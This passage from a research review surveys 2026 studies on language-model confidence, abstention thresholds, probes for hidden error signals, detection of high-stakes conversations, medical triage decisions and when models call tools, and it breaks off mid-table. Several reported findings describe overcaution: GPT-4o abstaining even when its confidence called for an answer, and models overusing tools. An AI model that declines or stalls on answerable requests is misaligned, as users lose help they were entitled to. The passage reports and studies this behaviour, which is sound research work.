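A model's activations can contain signs of an error that the model doesn't use when it rates its confidence. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. While solving a math problem, the model used 30 instead of 7 for the number of days in a week, then rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. A probe on its activations gave an error score of 0.93.

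*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's confidence affects its behavior. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and recorded the calibrated probability of the option it chose as a measure of its confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, mostly those on which it had been less confident. A drop of ten percentage points in confidence raised the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence affected abstention about ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of outside information did. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B showed a similar pattern. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4%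 of questions.

To test whether low confidence causes a model to abstain, researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a technique called steering. They took the average difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted it while the model answered 500 others. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of these. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest toward high confidence cut it to 7.0%. The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to shifting confidence between the answers and the option to abstain, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

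The steering experiment shows that these activations control abstention, but it is less clear that they represent confidence alone. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The pattern they added may therefore have included a tendency to abstain as well as low confidence.

Abstaining also did not make the remaining answers much more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 63.7% when it had to answer everything to 69.1% when it answered 43% of the questions. Yet its calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If its confidence predicted correctness that well here, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would give an accuracy of at least 81%. Part of the gap may be due to the prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct option.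 Steering Gemma to answer 33.5% of the questions instead of 93% raised its accuracy only from 53.7% to 59.2%. Its activations just before the answer predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59.

In the last part of the study, the prompt told the models to abstain below a given confidence. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%, although the instruction called for an answer. Putting the decision rule's threshold in a prompt would therefore not be enough to make a model follow it. The confidence that models stated in words also helped predict when they would abstain, even though it was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

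### A circuit for answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the information needed. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared its highest score for a word that begins an answer with its highest score for one that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". In 97.6% of cases, the difference between the two scores correctly predicted whether the model answered or abstained.

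This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had information about which questions were answerable. They still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Semantic entropy did much worse, with average AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.60 depending on the model.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each component of the model and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them all. Most gates moved under this pressure, but those on a median of 5.2% of components did not, and these components make up the circuit. The components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining tend to be in later layers and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

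Strengthening or weakening either group of components in the models mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Moderately amplifying the abstaining components cut wrongly answered unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongly declined answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components did roughly the reverse.

A small classifier that read the circuit's components separately made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models did by themselves, and cut wrongly declined questions to 12.7%. Without retraining, it improved decisions on two other question sets by an average of 6.9 points.

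These results concern questions the model lacks the information to answer, such as a request for a child's dose without the child's weight. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a misremembered voting deadline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests why those errors may be harder to recognize. The model's activations must contain its decision about whether to refuse, because the model makes that decision, but they need not represent whether an answer is correct, since that depends on the world.

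### Why a model can't catch all its own errors

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) used a form of P(True) to test self-verification, in which a model checks its own answer without outside help. Five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters chose the answer option with the highest average probability per token, then judged whether that choice was correct.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the self-check clearly helped three of the five models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using the self-check instead of average probability as the confidence signal lowered error at 80% coverage from 0.369 to 0.271. The share of questions it could answer with at most 10% errors rose from 0.9% to 46.3%.

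Average probability was a weak baseline, though. Adding up the tokens' log-probabilities instead of averaging them gave an error of 0.235 at the same coverage, without a second prompt. The self-check was better at telling right answers from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.886 against 0.753, but the two methods sometimes choose different answers, and summing seems to have chosen better ones.

The self-check was much less useful on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The Qwen model's error at 80% coverage fell only from 0.444 to 0.395, compared with 0.375 using the summed probability. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, the AUROC dropped from 0.562 to 0.363, so its self-check tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. Rewording the prompt changed the AUROC of another small model from 0.548 to 0.620.

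A model that rechecks its reasoning may notice a slip but miss a misconception it learned in training, because the same training shapes both its answer and its judgment of that answer. Phalod offers a similar explanation but notes that the experiment doesn't prove it, since the two sets of questions differ in many ways.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tests the idea more directly by separating errors that a model repeats from errors that vary between attempts. Existing detection methods reached AUROCs of up to about 0.90 on varying errors. On repeated errors, semantic entropy did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. Trained probes did better but still lost much of their accuracy, especially on a dataset they had not been trained on.

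In the registration deadline example, a model that had learned an old date well could give it ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy would be zero, the same as for a correct date it had learned well. Only a source outside the model's memory, such as the election office's website, could show whether the date was correct.

Reasoning before answering can make it harder to tell from a model's answers when it is wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Sometimes, high answer probability went with right answers when reasoning was off but with wrong answers when it was on.

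### From one subject to another

To recognize which claims need checking in any subject, a model needs a signal that works on subjects it wasn't trained on. Such signals transfer well when the new questions resemble the old ones. Davidov and colleagues used a probe to stop unpromising answers, and it transferred between GSM8K (grade-school math) and OlympiadBench (competition problems). When trained on GSM8K, the probe did nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench. Its performance dropped slightly more in the other direction, but it still beat all the competing methods. Both datasets are mathematics, so this shows transfer across difficulty but not across subjects.

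*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one of three sets of general factual questions also worked on the other two, but failed widely on other kinds of task.

Such failures occur partly because a probe can learn accidental clues, such as wrong answers tending to be longer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained probes to detect whether that word fit. They balanced the examples so that neither the answer's length nor the added word helped on its own. After training only on trivia, the probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new set of factual questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on another about more obscure subjects. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons, but the models were small and the scores were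 modest.

Transfer to a more distant subject can fail almost completely. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a probe trained on math problems had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge. Combining signals does not easily solve this, since Althoubi's learned mixture of six signals brought no improvement outside the subjects it was trained on.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may represent correctness differently for different tasks. In two small models, the activation patterns that marked right answers on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and TruthfulQA were nearly unrelated to one another. A pattern from ARC-Challenge helped on related MMLU subjects but not on TruthfulQA. The paper is also titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its stronger claims about hidden knowledge call for caution.

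Some probes work on subjects they weren't trained on. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes transferred to varying degrees among statements about cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Training on word definitions worked best, perhaps because they covered the most varied topics. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. But ready-made statements may be easier to judge than a model's own answers, because the model's wrong answers are already plausible by its own estimates. Kadavath and colleagues raised the same difficulty about P(True).

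Nearly perfect results on familiar data can be misleading. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes on a model's early layers that judged the truth of simple statements almost perfectly. When the statements contained "not", the same probes misclassified nearly all of them. Probes on middle layers did not have this problem.

More varied training data may help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B generalized across five types of truth, but that probes trained on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not generalize to those five. Probes trained on all the types together did well on every type. The model therefore has some signal common to all of them, but this result does not show whether such a probe would work on a type missing from its training data.

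## Recognizing high stakes and acting on them

The decision rule sets a higher threshold when an error would do more harm. To apply it, a model has to distinguish risky requests from harmless ones and then answer the risky ones more cautiously. Researchers have mostly studied these two abilities separately. Those who study the second usually state in the prompt how bad an error would be, so the model doesn't have to recognize the stakes itself.

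### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to identify conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Each probe turned the per-token activations into one score for the conversation. Probes that used only the last token did poorly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole exchange. For most of their tests, the researchers used a probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily.

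GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. When the researchers simply asked it for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, certain words revealed which were which. So they had GPT-4o invent a wide range of situations first, then write messages for each in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. They also trained a simple classifier on the words in each text, ignoring their order, and removed any example whose label it could predict from a word such as "minor" or "trivial".

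The researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, which included medical records, doctor-patient conversations, and attempts to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The average AUROC was above 0.91. Language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well when asked or trained to rate the same conversations, but they needed roughly a million times as much computation. The probes need so little computation because they use activations the chatbot has already computed.

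A probe with a high AUROC can still make many errors when high-stakes conversations are rare. With the cutoff set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations triggered a false alarm, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model classifier detected 55%. If 200 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would find 86, miss 114, and raise 98 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe is not good enough to use alone where false alarms affect users, for example by showing them unnecessary warnings. They suggest using it as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a larger model.

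A few labeled examples from the setting where a probe will be used improve it considerably. Adding 32 labeled conversations from the same source as a test dataset, half of them high-stakes, improved the probe, and adding more made it outperform the best language model classifier. A hospital could therefore adapt a general probe to its own patients' questions without much labeling.

The test was easier than real use would be, because the AUROC covers only clear cases. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation in the training and test data from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded conversations with ratings from 4 to 7 or uncertain ratings. People who labeled some of the conversations mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but the probe may still have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes instead of a broader concept.

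Single words could still mislead the probe. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its rating when the researchers removed "emergency". Jokes and phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious case.

The probe also measures stakes in a different sense from the one that matters for verification. Its high-stakes conversations include requests for help with harassment or money laundering, where a correct answer causes the harm. It also scores whole conversations, although claims within one answer can differ greatly in importance. An answer about a child's fever may say both where to buy a thermometer and how much medicine to give, and a high score for the conversation does not show which claim needs a warning.

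### Why models guess

Even if a model's activations show that the stakes are high, its training may have taught it to guess anyway. Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word, and they prove that this leads to some false statements even when the training text contains no errors. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. In a simplified setting, the share of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

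Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. But developers choose their methods by test scores, and most tests give no credit for declining. Kalai and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier, this reduced false answers from all four frontier models they tried. But the models also declined some questions they would have answered correctly. This lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who compared only accuracy would reject the method.

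Their remedy, which they call an open rubric, is to state the scoring rule in the question. One version includes the instruction "abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and the rule that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. When errors carry no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess.

Stating the rule can change which model looks more accurate. Without it, o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly and the more cautious GPT-5-mini answered 16.0%. When the prompt told both models to guess, caution no longer lowered GPT-5-mini's score, and it got 21.8% right compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

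Kalai and colleagues then gave the four frontier models thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. The table shows their scores when a wrong answer loses one point, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. A model that declined every question would score zero.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with the check for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
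| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule improved every score, and the check for agreement improved them further. At the higher thresholds, where a wrong answer loses three or nine points, all four models had become more cautious but still scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

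### When penalties in the prompt have little effect

Other researchers found that models respond much less to stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* introduced a test called RiskEval, in which the prompt states a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions ranged from grade-school math to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions written by experts. The models' abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, but this is appropriate because a penalty isn't evidence about whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

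At a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, across penalties of 10 and above, the ten models' decisions about whether to answer matched their own stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time. A higher figure is not necessarily better, because a model that always claims to be 99% sure can answer nearly everything and still be consistent.

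The researchers also made the decision for the models by applying the rule to their stated confidence. This improved all ten models' scores at high penalties. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every model still scored below zero, so declining everything would have been better. The models were too overconfident for the rule to work well. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91% and differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points.

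Moon examined why a model might abstain more without following the threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training. Moon gave them Kalai and colleagues' rule at several thresholds, with and without an added line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

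| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. The models were mostly responding to the offer of a way to abstain, so this jump is not evidence that they had become careful about errors. Even with no scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

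Undue pessimism could explain the flat second row, since a model that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right should decline them at every threshold in the table. When Moon instead estimated the chance of success from the models' own self-checks, 46% of the answers came out above the 0.5 threshold, and 71% of those were correct. Without the line, the models' decisions were also inconsistent. On average, 13.5% of questions received a set of decisions across five thresholds that no fixed beliefs could justify, and for one version of a model the figure was 40%.

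Rewording the same rule also had large effects. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A sentence that let the models say "I don't know", without mentioning a threshold, led to 55%.

Moon also removed the need for self-knowledge by showing a model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asking whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models did better, Qwen3-14B with 0.46 and Phi-4 with 0.31. But their ability to compare two numbers in a prompt barely carried over to judging their own answers. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

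### Moving the threshold outside the model

If a model does not follow a threshold in its prompt, a developer can apply one afterwards. Moon told each model never to abstain, recorded its answer, and kept the answer only if the model's P(True) score exceeded the threshold. Before applying the threshold, Moon had to recalibrate the scores by adjusting them to match how often such answers were right in a sample with known answers. With this method, raising the threshold could never increase the number of answers. The models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" line, they had answered between 7% and 9% at all three thresholds.

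At 0.5, the external threshold clearly scored better than the line. At 0.75, the difference was too small to be certain of, and at 0.9, both methods scored about the same as declining every question. The gain at 0.5 seems to have come from answering more questions. When both methods answered the same number, Moon found no clear evidence that using P(True) led to a better selection of questions.

The external threshold worked less well on questions of a different kind. Moon recalibrated the scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, whose questions cover subjects from famous to obscure. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored lower than they did with the "I abstain" line, and lower than if they had declined every question. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA instead, the models declined too often but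 still scored higher than with the line at a threshold of 0.5. The same self-check score apparently meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA, so a cutoff learned on TriviaQA let too many errors through. A developer who relies on an external threshold therefore needs labeled questions similar to those users will ask.

Moon also tried training a model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow the threshold, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Another copy, trained on four thresholds, did answer more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. However, asking for a reply of a few words removed almost all the abstention in both copies. At a threshold of 0.75, the first copy went from answering 1% of questions to answering more than 93%.

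These were small experiments on one model, and other training methods may work better. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method did not make models behave differently at different stated thresholds, and proposes a new method that trains models to adapt to the stated threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead trains a separate model for each penalty.

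### Emergency triage

Models respond much more strongly to stated consequences in some medical decisions. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service released early that year, on written descriptions of patients. It failed to recommend immediate emergency care in more than half of the clear emergencies. It advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or with approaching respiratory failure to seek care within a day or two.

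Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalyzed these cases to find out whether the failures came from poor diagnosis or from a poor weighing of the two possible errors. The model can miss an emergency or send someone to hospital unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is r times as costly as an unnecessary visit, the model should recommend emergency care whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

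1/(1 + r).

If a missed emergency and a false alarm are equally bad, the model should recommend action when the probability of an emergency is above 50%. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, this threshold falls to about 9%. High stakes lower the threshold here because recommending action is the cautious choice, but they raise the threshold for answering a factual question.

The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. They compared the two across many cases to work out the cost ratio that best explained the model's choices. They did this first with no instruction about costs, then with seven ratios stated in ordinary language, from 1:100 to 100:1. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning.

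In the main comparison, the models ranked patients by urgency very well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. They included GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients. When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of the danger therefore seems to have come from how the service turned its assessment into advice.

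The threshold explains only part of the missed emergencies. Lowering it should normally catch more emergencies but also raise more false alarms, so catching more without raising more false alarms suggests that the original decisions were also inconsistent. Yamin and colleagues found that the service caught fewer emergencies than decisions based on GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have caught at the same rate of false alarms. They could not test the service itself because that version is no longer available and its instructions were never public.

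The models varied in how closely they followed a stated ratio. GPT-5.4 followed it well even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed it closely when they reasoned first, but hardly responded to it with reasoning off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. Stating the probability threshold instead of the cost ratio gave similar results.

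### Why the results differ

Model capability probably explains part of the disagreement. Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters, and when the prompt supplied the probability, the larger model in three model families responded more to the threshold than the smaller one. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test at least moved in the right direction. But capability cannot explain all of the disagreement, since RiskEval included Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are much more capable than Moon's models.

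Reasoning helped GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek substantially in triage. It did not help similarly in RiskEval, where DeepSeek-V3.2's choices on Humanity's Last Exam agreed with its stated confidence 18% of the time without reasoning and 12% with it.

The kind of choice a model faces may matter more. A triage model chooses between two pieces of advice, and either one is a complete answer. In the other experiments, caution meant giving no answer, which most tests treat as failure. GPT-5-mini was tested in both RiskEval and the triage study. Penalties barely changed how often it abstained in RiskEval, but in the triage study, with reasoning on, its advice closely followed the stated severity of medical errors. The studies differed in too many other ways to prove that the kind of choice caused this, but capability alone does not easily explain the contrast.

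The models also had to judge a probability about a patient in triage, but about their own answer in the other experiments. Moon found that the small models responded more to a threshold when the prompt described a quiz in general terms, without a real question or their own answer. The average response rose from 0.037 to 0.18, and some versions of Tulu 3 went from about 0.04 to as much as 0.51. Moon cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models made better choices when the decision whether to answer was presented on its own, or when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected value in separate steps. Developers may get better decisions by having the model answer first and then decide whether to give that answer.

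The studies also measured success differently. Yamin and colleagues compared a model's choices with its own probabilities, so an overconfident model could pass. Kalai and colleagues compared answers with the truth, so a model could account for a stated penalty perfectly and still lose points because it misjudged how often it was right.

Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o responded overcautiously to stated thresholds, which places it between these extremes. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. Capable models thus fairly often adjust their behavior in the direction an instruction calls for, but less often by the right amount.

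### When nobody states the stakes

People who ask a chatbot about a filing deadline rarely say what would happen if the answer were wrong, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a threshold. They point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit, and that overstating the capacity on a sign is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. Even a model that follows stated penalties perfectly would need to infer how harmful an error would be when the user doesn't say.

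Yamin and colleagues' results from tests that did not state the costs of errors give some evidence that models recognize high stakes. Judged by their own probability estimates, the models treated a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary visit, although nobody had told them to. How much worse varied widely with the model and its level of reasoning, which makes the default hard to predict. This apparent caution can also be misleading, because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance of an emergency for patients who nearly all need a hospital, and refers only those above 25%. That threshold is cautious by the model's own estimates, since it treats a missed emergency as three times as bad as an unnecessary visit, but the model would still send those patients home.

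Larger sums of money also make some models more cautious. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered models gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Four frontier models became more risk-averse as the amounts grew, while two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at the top of the range its risk premium, roughly the share of the expected payout it would give up for certainty, reached about 8%. The models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of human behavior in their training text, or later training may have made them cautious. The gambles gave the stakes in dollars, so the models did not have to infer them from a situation.

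In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested a more realistic kind of inference. They wrote scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security, and used professional rules to define a good answer. In one experiment they changed how serious the consequences were but kept the professional rule the same, so an ideal model would have acted the same way in both versions. For example, a doctor's duty to be open with a patient applied in both. The table shows how often the 12 models' recommendations fit the rules, and two of the most striking individual results.

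| Recommendations that fit the professional rule | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios, average of 12 models | 83.4% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, honesty in medicine | 8.8% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B, confidentiality in medicine | 92.5% | 30.0% |

The models clearly detected the stakes, since their advice changed with them. Llama 3.1 70B almost always withheld information from patients when the consequences seemed minor and always disclosed it when they seemed serious. This tendency to disclose more at high stakes led to worse advice about confidentiality. Ten of the 12 models were less likely to follow the confidentiality rule at high stakes, because they became more likely to reveal a patient's information even though the case was not serious enough for an exception. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that severity makes models more likely to disclose, whether or not disclosure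 is right.

Naming the profession made little difference. The models' recommendations fit the rules 89.1% of the time when the scenario named it and 88.1% when they had to infer it from the details. This suggests they did not depend on words such as "doctor" or "lawyer" to recognize the setting.

The size of the stakes effect is fairly reliable. The three language models that did the grading often disagreed with one another, but each found a difference of 9 to 11 percentage points between high and low stakes. A much larger effect in one group of national security scenarios disappeared when only one of the three did the grading. No doctors, lawyers or other professionals checked the scenarios or the rules behind them.

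Models can therefore infer stakes without being told, and the stakes affect what they do. There is much weaker evidence that high stakes make them more careful about their own uncertain claims. Disclosing more to a patient or referring more people to hospital is different from flagging a doubtful fact or declining to state it. The medical disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues counted did not increase with the stakes, since they were rarest in answers about medication.

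None of these experiments tested the ability directly. A direct test would ask for the same uncertain fact in two conversations, one where an error would be harmless and one where it could make someone lose their vote or take the wrong dose. Neither conversation would mention a penalty. The test would compare how often the model flagged the claim or declined to make it in each. A model that adjusts to a stated penalty of 20 points could still fail this test if it doesn't infer from the conversation that the penalty should be that large.

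## Recognizing that a check is needed and cannot be made

To know when to say "I couldn't check this voter registration deadline," a model has to recognize that its memory is not reliable enough for the question, that a particular tool could answer it, and that the tool is missing or has failed. It can get any of these judgments wrong. For example, it may be unsure of the deadline but answer without searching, or it may search, find nothing useful and give a date anyway.

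Much of the research on the first two judgments aims to reduce the time and fees spent on searches and calculations, so its results include counts of unnecessary tool calls as well as missing ones.

### Using a tool only when it is needed

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a test called When2Tool with 18 kinds of task, each in easy, medium and hard versions. The tasks fall into three groups. Calculations range from small sums to arithmetic in the trillions, factual questions from the capital of France to invented events that no training text could mention, and procedures from predicting the output of a one-line program to following a program through 20 rounds.

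In tests, six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters used tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced the calls but also removed many that they needed, and accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on easy tasks and 11 on hard ones. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool could lower accuracy even more. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described calling a tool without producing a valid call.

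The models' activations contained better information than their behavior suggested. Sun and colleagues had each model attempt the tasks without tools and trained a probe to predict its failures from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probes had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across all tasks and 0.83 to 0.91 on medium tasks alone, so they did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. They may still have learned only which kinds of task each model tends to fail.

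A developer can act on the probe's output by writing the first sentence of the model's reply and letting the model continue from there. If the probe predicts success, the sentence states that the model can solve the task directly. Otherwise, it states that the model needs a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. Most of the saved calls were on easy and medium tasks. The Llama models partly ignored the added sentence, and getting the same control over them required forcing the format of the reply.

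Other models use tools too little. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. They counted a tool as needed if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Then they offered the models a calculator for the arithmetic and a search engine for the questions. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often each model used the tool.

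| Model | Calculator, when needed | Calculator, when not needed | Search, when needed | Search, when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

Every model searched on fewer than half of the TruthfulQA questions that it couldn't answer reliably. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator more often on problems it could already solve than on those it couldn't.

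Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In the later layers, just before the reply began, the two patterns of activation were nearly unrelated. In most cases where a model called a tool it didn't need, or didn't call one it needed, its activations still correctly indicated whether it needed the tool. The need for a tool was harder to read from the activations on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic, which fits the earlier finding that models are bad at noticing misconceptions they have learned. Cheng and colleagues assume that the first probe's output shows what the model recognizes, but a probe can find information that the model never uses.

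### Learning from the model's own attempts

A developer can also train the model itself to make better decisions about tools. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts each task many times, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The reward for tool use usually depends only on the final answer, so an unnecessary search in a successful attempt earns as much credit as a search that found the answer.

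Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, address this with a method called CARL. They divide each attempt into segments: writing a request to a tool, condensing what comes back, and giving the final answer. An extra output on the model, called a critic, estimates the chance of a correct final answer at each boundary between segments. The credit for a segment is the change in that estimate,

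credit = V(after) − V(before),

where V is the critic's estimate. For the final segment, the actual result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) replaces V(after).

Suppose the critic estimates a 30% chance of success before a search and 80% after it. The search gets 0.5 in credit, and a correct final answer gets the remaining 0.2. If the critic had started at 95%, the search could have gotten at most 0.05, so training would hardly encourage it. A search that returns misleading text can get negative credit even if the model recovers and answers correctly.

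The critic is trained on the model's own successes and failures, so its estimates reflect what that model has learned. In one example, it estimated a 32% chance that a 3-billion-parameter model would answer a question correctly, and a 71% chance for a 7-billion-parameter model. A search raised the estimate for the smaller model but not for the larger one, which had already learned the fact.

Kumar and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 on about 170,000 questions that involved either arithmetic or combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The next table compares the larger version with Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only the final answer, on three sets of search questions. The researchers counted a question as answerable from memory if the original model got it right at least once in five attempts without tools.

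| | Search-R1 | CARL |
|---|---|---|
| Used a tool when memory could not answer | 95.4% | 97.8% |
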